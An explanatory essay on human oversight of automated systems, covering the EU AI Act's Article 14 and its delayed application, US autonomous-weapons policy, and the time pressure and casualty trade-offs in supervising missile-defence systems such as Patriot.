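Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). This category includes some AI used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a button or something similar. That last requirement presupposes that a safe halt exists, which is usually true of software that sorts job applications but not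 of an aircraft in flight.

Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal study, objects that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. The criticism is fair, because telling Uber's operator about automation bias would have done little to counter the effect of watching a car drive itself for hours.

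These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to Leaseurope (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late technical standards as one reason for the amendments.

Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to self-driving cars or aircraft, because the Act leaves most regulation of vehicles and aviation to those sectors' own laws. The July amendments moved machinery into the same group. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, so the substance of Article 14 can still apply to a product through its sector's own law.

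The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. It also includes a rule for leaving the operational envelope. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

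Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for copying the phrase about human judgment from the 2012 version without clearing up its ambiguity. The vagueness is useful because the right amount of judgment differs between a torpedo and a drone, but it makes the duty hard to enforce. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly has added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force.

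### Missile defence

A weapon that shoots down incoming missiles is a hard case for human oversight. Suppose a base's radar detects a missile 21 km away, flying at 700 m/s, which will arrive in 30 seconds. If the defenders must launch an interceptor at least 15 seconds before impact, an operator has 15 seconds to decide. An operator who needs five seconds to check each target can approve three shots. If twelve missiles arrive together, nine will get through unless the system fires by itself.

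Under US policy, new autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The Department of Defense exempts weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people on board against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. To qualify, the weapons must be supervised by an operator and must select objects, not people, as targets. This arrangement is closest to having a human on the loop, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

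The supervisor can't improve the individual shots, but may know things that the radar can't detect. An air traffic controller might warn that an airliner has strayed off course, or headquarters might report that friendly aircraft are coming home early. The supervisor can then order a cease-fire, which covers every target at once and can still be useful minutes after the first shot. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile, and its crew fired. Requiring human approval did not help because the crew had little to go on except the system's classification.

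Calling a halt isn't automatically safe either. Patriots were also shooting down Iraqi missiles, so switching them off would have exposed the troops they protected. Suppose that an incoming missile would kill 20 people at a base, that an interceptor always destroys its target, and that the object on the screen might instead be a friendly aircraft with a crew of two. Counting only expected deaths, the operator should hold fire if the chance that it is friendly exceeds

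20 ÷ (20 + 2) ≈ 91%

If it might be an airliner with 150 people on board, the threshold falls to 20 ÷ 170, or about 12%. Nobody can do this arithmetic in 15 seconds, but a commander can do it the day before, by deciding where and for how long the system may fire on its own, which flight paths it must leave alone, and what news should make the operator switch the system off.
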